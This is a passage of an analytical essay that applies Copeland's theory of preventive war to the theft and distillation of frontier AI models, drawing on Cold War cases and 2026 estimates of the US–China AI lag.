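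Eisenhower rejected preventive war because he doubted that victory would leave anything worth having, a different objection from the Harmon committee's doubt that bombing could defeat the Soviet Union. He asked a group of officers what they would do with a victory that left a starving, ungoverned territory from the Elbe to Vladivostok. By the end of 1954, his official security policy ruled out both preventive war and acts intended to provoke war.

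### Containment and crises in Copeland's account

In *The Origins of Major War*, Copeland argues that Truman turned to containment in 1945 because American officials feared what the Soviet Union might become if it recovered from the war and drew on the resources of Europe and Asia. This fear did not depend on a belief that Stalin was already planning to attack. The United States sought overseas bases, helped to rebuild western Germany and Japan, and kept its atomic knowledge to itself. On Copeland's account, the fear of decline made the Americans partly responsible for the Cold War, but it did not lead to a major war because milder measures seemed likely to preserve their position.

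The timing gives this argument some support, since American policy hardened again when the monopoly ended. In January 1950 Truman ordered work on the hydrogen bomb to go ahead, and a large rearmament followed. But the Soviet Union had also imposed communist governments in Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin, and in 1950 its North Korean ally invaded the South. A government that reacted only to Soviet behaviour, with no theory about long-term decline, might have adopted many of the same policies. Copeland's strongest evidence is therefore from 1945, before most of these events.

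Copeland treats the Cuban missile crisis as a case of power oscillation rather than lasting decline. By 1962 the United States was far ahead in nuclear weapons that could reach its rival's territory. Khrushchev secretly sent medium- and intermediate-range missiles to Cuba, which would have roughly doubled the number of Soviet missiles able to hit the United States. Copeland argues that Kennedy feared this shift and accepted a serious risk of war to reverse it before the missiles were ready. Kennedy chose a naval blockade over an air strike or an invasion. The Soviet Union removed the missiles in return for a public American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret one to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

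The choice of a crisis over a war fits Copeland's theory well, but Kennedy's motive is less clear. On the first day of discussions, the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said he thought the missiles didn't change the strategic balance at all, although the Joint Chiefs thought they changed it substantially. Kennedy also worried about how the missiles would look to allies and voters, especially since he had publicly warned against them. If he acted on McNamara's judgement, the United States risked nuclear war over its credibility when little real decline was at stake.

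### Striking China's nuclear programme, 1963–64

Kennedy's government also considered using force to stop China, a much weaker country, from getting the bomb. *Whether to "Strangle the Baby in the Cradle"* (Burr and Richelson, 2000) traces the discussion through declassified records. In January 1963 Kennedy told the National Security Council that the main purpose of test ban talks with Moscow was to halt or delay a Chinese bomb. His national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, told the head of the CIA that the president thought a nuclear China would be "intolerable". Bundy later dismissed all this as talk, but the records include contingency plans for air attacks.

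In April 1963 the Joint Chiefs listed options against China that ranged from sabotage and blockade to a tactical nuclear weapon. Their acting chairman, Curtis LeMay, advised that using overt force to make China accept a test ban was unrealistic, though Soviet cooperation would improve the odds. In July Kennedy told his envoy in Moscow to ask whether Khrushchev would act against China's nuclear programme or accept American action. Khrushchev replied that nuclear weapons would make China more restrained. In September Chiang Ching-kuo, the son of Taiwan's ruler, proposed a commando raid. Kennedy questioned whether 300 to 500 men could be flown to the suspected reactor at Baotou without being shot down.

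Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, meanwhile concluded in an October 1963 study that a Chinese bomb would not alter the balance of military power in Asia, because American forces could reach China's territory while China could not hit the United States. The Diplomat's *How a State Department Study Prevented Nuclear War With China* (2017) quotes his judgement that even intercontinental missiles would not remove this "basic asymmetry". Johnson expected political trouble, since China's neighbours might become more accommodating to it, but thought existing American policies could deal with that.

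In April 1964 he finished a second study, on direct action. He identified several problems:

- An air attack would take a great many sorties, and American intelligence might not have found all the targets.
- Success would buy perhaps four or five years, after which China would probably have rebuilt underground and with better air defences.
- China might retaliate against Taiwan or American bases.
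- Without a wider war to justify it, an attack would do the United States heavy political damage abroad.

Johnson thought a covert raid was the most politically feasible option if the United States could deny involvement, but he preferred to hold it in reserve in case China attacked a neighbour. Later in 1964, George Rathjens, an arms control official, disputed Johnson's analysis, arguing that losing two or three major cities would hurt the United States far more than China. He also thought Johnson had given too little weight to the chance that a strike would discourage other countries from building bombs.

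On 15 September 1964 Lyndon Johnson approved his advisers' recommendation to let China's nuclear test happen rather than take unprovoked military action alone. They left open an attack if war broke out for other reasons and wanted to approach Moscow again. The Soviet ambassador showed no interest, which Burr and Richelson think effectively settled the matter. Johnson was also running for election as the peace candidate and wanted to avoid a war with China over Vietnam.

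China tested its bomb on 16 October. American analysts had assumed it would use plutonium from Baotou, but it used enriched uranium from Lanzhou. The analysts had described the Lanzhou enrichment plant as behind schedule when it was already producing material for the bomb. A raid on Baotou alone would therefore have risked war without stopping the test.

China was not competing for first place in 1964, so Copeland's theory wouldn't predict a major war. The case is more useful as evidence about limited strikes. A president called a development intolerable and had military plans within a year, but officials who estimated its effects thought the loss was too small to justify the risk.

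### Why the United States held back, and what would carry over to AI

The difficulty of winning quickly best explains why the United States did not attack the Soviet Union before 1950, because American planners cited it. It explains less about 1954, when the United States had ten times as many bombs as in 1949. By then, the likely destruction on both sides and how little a victory would gain mattered more. Both reasons would still apply to a war between the United States and China, since both countries have nuclear weapons, but they would do less to deter a government from sabotage.

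Sabotage would also affect an AI program differently from a nuclear one. Bombing the Soviet Union's first plutonium reactor would have stopped its supply of plutonium, whatever its scientists knew. Destroying one computer that holds a stolen AI model achieves little if there are copies elsewhere. An attacker would have to destroy enough chips or power supplies to keep the rival from running those copies. The rival could eventually replace both, so the attack would only delay it, as in Johnson's study of China.

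Of the explanations for American restraint, superior potential power fits Copeland's theory best. NSC-68 estimated that the American economy was nearly four times the size of the Soviet one. This advantage didn't preserve the monopoly, because a much smaller economy was enough to build a bomb, but it gave American leaders alternatives to war. They could outspend the Soviet Union, support allies and develop the next weapon. An AI leader that can keep training better models has similar alternatives. The economic comparison applies less well to AI, because China's economy is about two-thirds the size of America's at market exchange rates and larger than America's when adjusted for prices.

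It is hard to know how much moral and domestic limits mattered. Truman and Eisenhower publicly rejected preventive war, which supports Schweller's view of democracies. Yet Nitze's team put the military objections ahead of the moral one, and Kennedy's officials studied covert raids they could deny. These limits seem to have restrained open surprise attacks more than secret ones. They would probably still discourage an elected government from starting a war over AI, but would do less to prevent a cyberattack on a rival's data centre.

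Uncertainty about the rival would carry over most fully to AI. In 1949 the Americans didn't know about the theft or how near the Soviet Union was to a bomb, and in 1964 they misidentified the source of China's bomb material. An AI developer might likewise miss a theft, or discover it without learning how much the thief had gained. But a nuclear test gave American leaders physical evidence of what their rival could do. If a rival keeps its best AI systems secret, there may be no comparable event to correct an exaggerated estimate.

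The atomic case is a poor guide to whether a leader's decline in AI would be permanent. Once the Soviet Union could make bombs, no American invention could restore the monopoly, and a better American bomb didn't make the Soviet one harmless. The theft of a single AI model would have such a lasting effect only if it gave the thief a military capability that the leader's later models couldn't neutralize.

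## Measurements of the AI lead and of what theft does to it

A thief who copies a leader's best model can at most erase the leader's lead, so the size of that lead limits the decline that theft can cause. The more careful estimates from 2026 put American AI developers roughly four to eight months ahead of Chinese ones. The estimates vary because evaluators test different models on different abilities, and some estimates don't compare the two countries at all.

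To measure a lag, an evaluator gives a follower's model a set of test tasks, called a benchmark, and checks how much earlier a leading model with an equal score came out. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) uses this method to put GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, 3.4 months behind, because OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached the same score on a benchmark index in early March. But by June, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 60 on the same index, compared with 51 for GLM-5.2. A follower can be only a few months behind by this measure and still be much less capable than the leader's newest model if the leader has just made a large jump.

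### How far behind, and behind whom

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the index. The leading developers took more than eight months to gain that many points, from GPT-5 in August 2025 to GPT-5.5 in April 2026. Scores rise in uneven steps, so points don't convert into months at a fixed rate, and how an evaluator matches models can change the estimated lag a good deal.

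The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measured only hacking ability. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), it found two Chinese open-weight models four to seven months behind the best closed ones, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. On short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched models from four months earlier. On a simulated attack against a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it matched only a model nearly seven months older. The institute considers the longer test weaker evidence because it has fewer such simulations, and it warns against applying its results to other abilities.

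Both estimates compare open models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones. American firms release some open models, such as OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Google's Gemma 4, and the Chinese firm Alibaba keeps some of its models closed, including Qwen 3.6 Plus. The best open models of 2026 have mostly been Chinese, so the lag between open and closed models is often similar to the lag between China and the United States. The two would differ more if a Chinese developer kept its best model closed or an American one released its best model openly. The open–closed lag is a better guide to how soon a small state or a criminal gang can get a given ability, since they can download open weights without having to steal them.

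Direct comparisons of the two countries tend to give a longer lag. Epoch AI finds that every model at the top of its index since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by seven months on average, never less than four or more than 14. The American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model released in April 2026, and put it about eight months behind, level with GPT-5.

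CAISI estimates an ability θ for each model and a difficulty δ for each task, such that the model succeeds with probability 1/(1 + e^−(θ − δ)). It then converts ability to a scale on which every additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. The American model GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, so GPT-5.5's odds of success on a given task were about 14 times as high. On a task where DeepSeek V4 Pro had a 50% chance of success, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time.

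DeepSeek's own published results imply a lag of only about two months. The difference comes from the choice of tests. On three mathematics competitions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored within three percentage points of GPT-5.5. On an unpublished CAISI test, in which models rewrite software in another programming language, it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%. Developers can tune a model to well-known public tests, deliberately or not. CAISI chose its tests before seeing the results. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, also finds that public benchmarks understate the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It adds that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers may rely on outside hosts that run open models badly.

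The table below adds the results from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and an October estimate listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

| Evaluator | Follower | Compared with | Ability | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese models | American models | General | 7 on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | American models | General | About 8 |
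| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | American models | General | About 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | American models | Hacking | About 4 |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open models | Closed models | General | 4 on average |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek V4 Pro | Closed models | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | Closed models | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

The October figure is a reason to doubt that the lag in hacking is steadily shrinking, although Epoch and the British institute use different tests. A lag measured in months can also hide qualitative differences in what models can do. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3, made by the Chinese company Moonshot AI, completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of the network attack, against 28.5 for the best American models. On a separate test with 41 software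 flaws, Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of its choosing on the target, while the best models did so for about 20 of the flaws.

Percentages can make the lead look much smaller. According to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, Bloomberg Intelligence calculated in October 2026 that the gap on the LiveBench benchmark had fallen to 3%, from 15% earlier in the year, with DeepSeek's newest model scoring 81.1 and Anthropic's 83.4. On another index, cited that November in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, the best American model scored 65 and the best Chinese one 47, a gap of 28%. Scores bunch together when a test is easy for all the leading models, so the 3% gap may be due as much to the test as to the models' abilities.

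Tom's Hardware also suggests that the Chinese lag could grow to nine months. The basis for that number is unclear, and the article treats Epoch's result on hacking as if it measured general ability. Nearly all of these estimates are based on released models. Developers in either country may be using better ones privately, so a government can't be sure how large the lead is even before a theft.

### Accusations and proof

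The most detailed official accusation of copying is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), in which the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of distilling American models since at least late 2024. They say the firms extracted billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) through millions of requests, and that the Chinese government probably knew. The firms allegedly hid their location by buying access from resellers and spread their requests over pools of paid accounts. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) describes one of the most recent allegations, that by mid-2026 Z.ai had taken billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to improve its models' reasoning.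 OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 only that April.

Developers had made similar claims earlier. In February 2026 Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold over 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. A developer can see requests on its own systems, so it is well placed to notice heavy automated use. Outsiders can't check those records, and linking an account bought through a reseller to a particular company takes judgement. The accusations are credible, but they come from the affected firms and their government.

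The benefit of the copying is harder to establish. ExecutiveGov's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of China AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) reports that the agencies believe distillation narrowed the performance gap and cut the cost of research and computing. That is not an estimate in months, and Tom's Hardware notes that several leading Chinese developers deny that distillation explains their progress. A few billion tokens is a tiny amount compared with the trillions that developers use in pre-training, when a model first learns from text. The copied answers could matter more in post-training, when developers teach a model to reason and carry out tasks. Qian's *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* cites an estimate that post-training's share of the computing at OpenAI and Anthropic rose from about 5% in early 2024 to a projected 55% by late 2026.

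If distillation stopped and the lag then grew, the increase would give some idea of how much distillation had helped. Something like this may have begun in late 2026, when American developers strengthened their defences and hid more of their models' reasoning. But Washington was also restricting Chinese firms' access to rented chips in other Asian countries, so if Chinese models fall further behind, it will be hard to tell which change was responsible.

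Prosecutors have proved one theft of AI secrets in court. In January 2026 a federal jury in San Francisco convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. He had copied confidential files about the chips and software in Google's AI data centres while secretly involved with Chinese technology companies. This know-how goes out of date more slowly than a copied model.

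Neither the agencies' advisory nor Ding's conviction shows that anyone has copied a current frontier model's weights. The weights of Meta's LLaMA leaked online in 2023, about a week after Meta began sharing them with researchers, but LLaMA was not the most capable model of its time. Theft of frontier weights by a rival state is therefore better treated as a possibility than as a documented event. The lack of proof is only weak evidence that no theft has occurred, since the United States took four years to identify Fuchs.

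### What limits a thief

Running stolen weights requires chips, though a few are enough for some purposes. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 on cloud servers with Nvidia's H200 and newer chips. UK AISI calculated that a simulated attack using 100 million tokens cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2. A government could therefore use a stolen model for hacking without a vast data centre.

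The thief would need far more computing power to use the model throughout its economy or to automate research. If a leader can run 100,000 copies of a model at once and the thief has a tenth of the computing power, the thief can run 10,000 and get about a tenth of the work done. Qian argues that China's binding constraint is its supply of advanced chips and memory, and that its abundant electricity can't make up for the shortage. *Sharper* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, presents distillation as one way that Chinese developers try to work around the shortage. The thief's engineers may also have to adapt a stolen model to different hardware. DeepSeek is already doing similar work as it moves its software from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's.

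The next obstacle is missing know-how, since weights come without the data and methods used to train them. Qian says that China's post-training data industry is at a very early stage, and that DeepSeek had about one-twentieth as many staff as Anthropic at the end of 2025. But stolen weights would partly make up for this, because the thief could distil from its own copy without limit, and the developer couldn't close the thief's accounts, alter the model's answers or hide its reasoning.

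A stolen model also falls behind as newer ones are released. The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026) reports that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July 2026 but had fallen to ninth by mid-September, as American firms released newer models. Kimi K3 is Moonshot's own model, but a stolen one would fall behind in the same way. Epoch AI finds that the top score on its index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, an unimproved copy of the top model would be 8 points behind after about seven months, which was the average gap between the top score and the best open models in early 2026. If that gap held, the copy would by then be no better than a model anyone could download.

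However, a model stays useful for longer than it keeps its rank. Remler (2026) argues in *Red Lines* that governments should ask what Chinese systems can do as well as how far behind they are, because a system that can run a cyber campaign by itself is dangerous even if an American one is better. Epoch's October tests of GLM-5.3 support this argument. The model turned published security fixes for Firefox into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each. The value of a stolen model for hacking may depend less on the leader's next model than on how quickly defenders use that next model to repair their systems.

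### How quickly a lead reopens

An invented example shows how much the thief's own abilities matter. Suppose the leader is seven months ahead and the follower advances at 0.6 of the leader's pace. The follower then steals the newest weights and learns to build on them. The gap falls to zero, but the follower still advances at 0.6 of the leader's pace, so the gap grows by 0.4 months each month and reaches 4 months after 10 months.

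A follower that can run the stolen copy but not improve it falls another month behind the leader every month. Its research continues, and after about 12 months its own models are better than the copy.

| Months since the theft | Gap if the follower builds on the copy | Gap if it only runs the copy | Gap without a theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 |
| 3 | 1.2 | 3 | 8.2 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 6 | 9.4 |
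| 10 | 4 | 10 | 11 |
| 12 | 4.8 | 11.8 | 11.8 |

The follower that builds on the copy keeps its seven-month gain for as long as neither side's pace changes, even as the gap reopens. After 17.5 months it is seven months behind again, but without the theft it would have been 14 months behind. The follower that only runs the copy loses the whole gain within a year.

Repeated theft prevents the lead from recovering. If the follower steals the newest model every six months and can build on it, the gap moves between 0 and 2.4 months and averages 1.2. If the follower can only run each stolen model, the gap moves between 0 and 6 months and averages 3.

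The figure of 0.6 is an assumption, and the evidence doesn't clearly support a better one. In Epoch's data, the rise from Alibaba's best model of July 2025 to Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 of April 2026 is about 8 points a year, or 0.56 of the leaders' usual 14. Measured from DeepSeek's model of December 2025, the rise is about 13 points a year, or 0.96 of the leaders' rate. Over a longer period, a lag that stays near seven months implies that the follower is keeping pace. But Chinese developers may have kept pace partly by distilling American models, in which case they would progress more slowly without copying.

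Theft alone never puts the follower ahead, because it can only copy models the leader already has. To overtake the leader, it must then advance faster. A stolen model that speeds up AI research might make that possible, but the leader has the same model and probably more chips to run it on. If the model doubled both countries' pace, the follower would still advance at 0.6 of the leader's rate, and the gap in ability would reopen twice as fast. To keep level, the follower would need the model to multiply its pace by 1.67 times the factor by which it multiplied the leader's.

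The follower could also get ahead if the leader slowed down. Qian quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who argues that American companies can slow down only as much as their lead over China allows. In the example, a leader seven months ahead could stop completely for almost 12 months before the follower caught up. If the leader stopped at all just after a theft, a follower able to build on the copy would overtake it.

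## What the theory predicts for a leader whose AI is being stolen

American AI developers lead China's by four to eight months, and theft can erase at most that lead. Under Copeland's theory, war is likely only if leaders expect a much larger loss to follow. The theory also doesn't determine which country is declining, because the measures that protect the American lead give Chinese leaders reason to expect that China will decline.

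### Which country is declining?

The United States is ahead and Chinese firms copy its models, so it looks like the declining leader. But the theory applies only if American leaders expect to lose ground, and they don't agree that they will. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* quotes Donald Trump as saying in September 2026 that the country led by "at least a year, maybe a year and a half", well above the careful estimates. Earlier that month the NSA, CISA and FBI had called distillation the "critical core" of Chinese firms' model development, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. An official who believes the agencies might expect the lead to shrink. But their claim also implies that Chinese firms would quickly fall behind if the copying stopped, which would make the American position stronger than it looks.

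China's developers have their own reasons for pessimism. In November 2026 the American government restricted their use of advanced chips in foreign data centres, while American developers were making distillation harder. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes both as attacks on methods these firms have long relied on. According to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), Moonshot AI expects its usual six months between major releases to stretch to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing. If each release still brought the same improvement, the company would progress at half its former pace or less. At half pace, a developer that had stayed seven months behind would be 13 months behind a year later. The effect might be smaller, since less frequent releases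 may each improve more.

Under Copeland's theory, China is not the most likely attacker because it is behind in AI. But he allows that the weaker of two great powers may attack if it expects to fall further. The American Interest (2018) describes a related danger in states that have been rising. Leaders who see that their country's potential has peaked, and that they may never reach the goals they promised, are tempted to fight before things get worse.

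This would fit China only if its leaders thought that AI will decide national power and that they can't catch up. There is little public sign that they think so. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) concludes that China isn't obviously talking or behaving as if it were racing to build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything. Chinese leaders could change their minds without announcing it.

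### The balance behind the AI lead

In Copeland's theory, the present military gap matters as much as the trend. The United States has far more nuclear warheads than China, but China has several hundred and could destroy American cities with a fraction of them. An AI lead widens the military gap only after the armed forces start using the better models, so losing the lead would hardly change the odds in a war next month. The leader in the earlier survival calculation had a 0.70 chance of surviving a war today. A government that expects nuclear retaliation should probably use a lower number, which makes waiting more attractive whatever happens to its AI lead.

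Whether a leader can recover depends on its economic and potential power, and the United States' prospects change with the time horizon. China has about four times as many people as the United States and generates more than twice as much electricity, but the United States and its allies control the supply of the most advanced chips. Over the next two years, American developers can probably outbuild anyone who copies them. Over twenty years, China might make enough of its own chips for its electricity and industry to matter more. An American president could worry about that long-term shift even without any model theft.

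The prediction also depends on how many great powers there are. No third country has AI developers close to the top American and Chinese ones, but Russia has a nuclear arsenal about as large as America's. If Russia counts as a great power, Copeland's theory predicts that the United States would start a major war only if it were markedly stronger than each of the other two, and even a victory might leave Russia the strongest state. If only the United States and China count, either might attack when they are roughly equal.

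As long as both countries can retaliate, neither has much reason to expect a deliberate attack by the other. Like Fearon's declining state, American leaders are more likely to fear a peace on worse terms, such as one in which they lose influence over allies in Asia. AI could bring back the fear of attack if it threatened nuclear forces. Rendall and colleagues report concerns that it could locate submarines and mobile missile launchers, or make missile defence work. They also cite Fearon's reply that even a superintelligent system would struggle to overcome countermeasures.

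A hard line also risks unintended war, and Taiwan makes that risk unusually high. A large share of the world's advanced chips comes from the island, which China claims. A confrontation over AI could therefore become tied up with a dispute in which both countries already plan for war.

### Four patterns of theft

If a thief copies one model once, the leader may lose its whole lead, but not for long. Within a year, a follower that can run the copy but not improve it will be as far behind as it would have been without the theft. The fall is certain once the theft has happened, although the leader may not know how well the thief can use what it took. Copeland would class this as a small power oscillation. His theory predicts that the leader would repair its security and perhaps protest. It might start a crisis, much as Kennedy did over the missiles in Cuba, if the model gave the thief a specific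 weapon, such as a reliable way into the American power grid.

Repeated theft makes the loss last. If the rival can copy each new model and build on it, the leader never gets far ahead, and it will expect this to continue for as long as its defences fail. Repeated theft doesn't make the loss larger, though, because a state whose rival only copies it can expect equality at worst. Distillation should reduce the leader's advantage less than theft does. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, based on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese documents, says the method can't reproduce all of a leading model's abilities or remove the need for advanced chips.

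Repeated copying could do more harm by reducing developers' revenue. A developer that spends billions of dollars on a model may not earn that money back if a rival sells something similar for much less a few weeks later. If investors then paid for fewer new models, the leader's own progress would slow. Copeland's theory predicts that the leader would respond with containment, through tighter security, export controls and penalties for the thief.

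The leader could face a deeper decline if its rival has more industry or electricity and can use them to advance faster. Suppose the rival is seven months behind and advances at 1.2 times the leader's pace. Without theft, it catches up after 35 months. If it steals the newest model and can build on it, it catches up immediately and is 7.2 months ahead three years later. The rival overtakes the leader because its greater resources let it advance faster, and the theft makes this happen almost three years sooner.

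Even then, a Chinese lead in models might not last, because the United States can copy too. American spies can steal Chinese weights, and anyone can download most of China's best models. Theft narrows the gap whichever country is ahead. Nobody can copy a power station or a chip factory over a network, so the American decline would be deep only if China could run many more copies of equally good models, or turn them into more weapons and goods. For now, China's shortage of advanced chips prevents this, so the decline is uncertain, though it would be hard to reverse if it came. In Copeland's theory, the leading state would try to prolong the shortage, and would consider starting a crisis if it saw that effort failing.

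A theft would be most dangerous just before AI began to speed up its own development. In this process, which researchers call an intelligence explosion, AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build the next ones even faster. If progress became ten times as fast, a seven-month lag would amount to nearly six years of progress at today's pace. A follower that stole the right model beforehand could start level with the leader instead of falling that far behind.

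Such a theft would mostly prevent the United States from rising to a commanding lead. With more chips, it should still stay ahead. It would face a deep decline only if the thief then moved faster, either with more computing power or by taking fewer precautions. Rendall and colleagues argue that developing advanced AI without regard for safety is faster and easier than developing it safely, so a leader that slowed down for safety after the theft could be overtaken, perhaps permanently.

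Nobody knows whether an intelligence explosion will happen. According to the same paper, policymakers will probably dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while they lack concrete evidence of it, which makes preventive war less likely. The danger would be greater, according to the paper, if a rival's systems were clearly improving themselves. In that case, Copeland's theory predicts a crisis and perhaps war. China would have the stronger motive to start one if it had failed to steal the model, because it would be the one left behind.

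The table uses invented numbers to show how much the patterns differ. It applies the earlier survival calculation, in which q is the probability of decline, a is the chance that the rival attacks afterwards, and s is the leader's chance of surviving that attack. Each of the two threshold columns assumes a different chance that the leader would survive a war today.

| Pattern | a | s | War if q exceeds (0.70 today) | War if q exceeds (0.40 today) | Predicted policy |
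|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single theft | 0.07 | 0.6 | never | never | Better security, protest |
| Repeated theft | 0.5 | 0.6 | never | never | Containment |
| Theft by a rival with greater resources | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.75 | never | Containment, then crisis |
| Theft before an intelligence explosion, after which the rival moves ahead | 0.8 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.75 | Crisis, possibly war |

Different numbers would change the thresholds, but in this calculation equality alone rarely gives a leader reason for war, and copying doesn't make the thief stronger than its victim. If a war today would be as destructive as a nuclear war probably would be, only the pattern in the last row could justify one, and only to a leader that was fairly sure that pattern was coming.

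### Cheaper remedies than war

Copeland's rational leader chooses the least dangerous measure that would work, which for theft usually means better security. Security could be worth it even if it delayed development by months. In the earlier example, a follower that steals and builds on a new model every six months limits the average lead to 1.2 months. Suppose the leader instead stopped all development for three months to secure its models before the first theft. The follower, advancing at 60% of the leader's normal pace, would gain 1.8 months, and the lead would still be 5.2 months when work resumed.

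Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, doubt that developers can soon secure their models against spies from the best-resourced states. They cite a five-level security scale on which only the highest level can withstand a top-priority operation by such a state. They put AI companies at level two or three and think it very unlikely that quick fixes over a few months could raise them to level four or five.

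But even imperfect security helps. If better defences meant the follower could steal a model only once a year instead of every six months, the average lead would double to 2.4 months. A government that expects its defences to improve also has a good reason not to fight, since it can treat its present losses as temporary.

Preventing distillation takes different measures. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) describes safeguards that Anthropic introduced that October. One stops users from altering the record of a conversation, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning. Anthropic also strengthened the separation between its older and newer models. Such measures may inconvenience honest customers, but they do very little harm compared with a military confrontation.

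A strike would also be poorly suited to the problem, since it can't retrieve the weights or guarantee that no copy survives. Because a thief could keep a hidden copy, it can't credibly promise to delete the weights, and returning them wouldn't settle the dispute. The two governments could instead negotiate over computing power, since large data centres are easier to find and count than files.

The leader may also discover a theft too late. If the follower can only run the copy, the leader's newest models will be six months ahead again six months after the theft. An attack at that point would punish the follower but prevent very little. The discovery is more useful as a warning that the thief may still have access and could take the next model too.

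A leader that can't reliably detect theft may mistake its rival's sudden progress for better research, or mistake better research for theft. In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House science office, said that the government had information that Moonshot had distilled Claude Fable 5 to develop Kimi K3. Moonshot said that it had improved the model through original changes to its architecture, according to TechCentral's *Beijing warns of retaliation over US threats to Chinese AI firms*. The right response depends on where Kimi K3 got its abilities, because better defences would slow Moonshot down much more if the source was Claude than if it was Moonshot's own research.

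Governments are also likely to respond most to the copying they can see. Distillation leaves a record of millions of requests on the victim's servers, while a careful theft of weights may leave no trace. Governments could therefore complain most about distillation, even though stolen weights transfer much more ability.

### How expected theft affects each side

Espionage may make a follower less likely to attack. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that a decisive advantage, one that lets a country dominate all others, probably requires a very large lead in AI. In their illustration, a country at capability level 30 might be able to dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. If a rival can always steal the latest model and has the skill to use it, nobody will get that far ahead. They use this as an argument against racing, but it also suggests that a follower that trusts its spies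 has less reason to attack in desperation.

That reassurance depends on the theft continuing to work. The same paper predicts that countries at risk of being left behind will consider sabotage and even missile strikes on data centres, especially if a rival seems close to a decisive advantage. Chinese leaders might also feel unsafe despite having the best American model, if American firms could run ten times as many copies of it.

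Expected theft lowers the value of being ahead, so the leader has less reason to fight a war for a lead that spies will soon erase. But a leader that expects its advantage to be brief may also want to use it quickly, like the state in the bargaining models that attacks during a temporary advantage. It would then have to win something lasting within a few months. It might be able to carry out a cyberattack in that time, but almost certainly not a decisive war against a nuclear power.

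The leader will also try to stop the theft, which removes the follower's reassurance. In the earlier example, repeated theft keeps the follower about a month behind, but without any theft it goes from seven months behind to almost twelve within a year. If American security measures fully succeeded, they would therefore replace a shallow American decline with a deeper and longer Chinese one. They would be more dangerous combined with tight chip controls, because China would lose its two main ways of catching up at once. Copeland's argument about trade implies that Chinese leaders would be less likely to act aggressively if they still expected to buy chips for civilian use, or thought they could soon make their own.

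The United States still has reasons to protect its models. Criminals and terrorists could steal them too, and China's leaders can't rely on theft to keep them safe when any software update might end it. But a government that stops the theft has a reason to offer its rival some other assurance at about the same time.

### What the two governments did in 2025 and 2026

American policy over these two years moved back and forth between accommodation and containment:

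| Date | American action | Place on Copeland's range |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Blacklists about 80 organisations, more than 50 of them in China | Containment |
| November 2025 | Suspends a rule extending its blacklist to subsidiaries | Accommodation |
| Early 2026 | Allows sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China | Accommodation |
| July 2026 | Accuses Moonshot of distillation and threatens sanctions | Deterrence |
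| September 2026 | Publishes its advisory on distillation | Containment |
| September 2026 | Agrees to an AI dialogue and an incident channel | Reassurance |
| November 2026 | Restricts Chinese firms' use of chips in foreign data centres | Containment |

The blacklist is the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts a company's access to American technology. ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list* reports that the additions of March 2025 included the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, which officials said had developed large AI models for military purposes. The academy said the decision had no factual basis. The listing was a response to China's military use of technology more than to theft, and American controls on advanced chips go back to 2022, so not every restriction is a reaction to a leaking lead.

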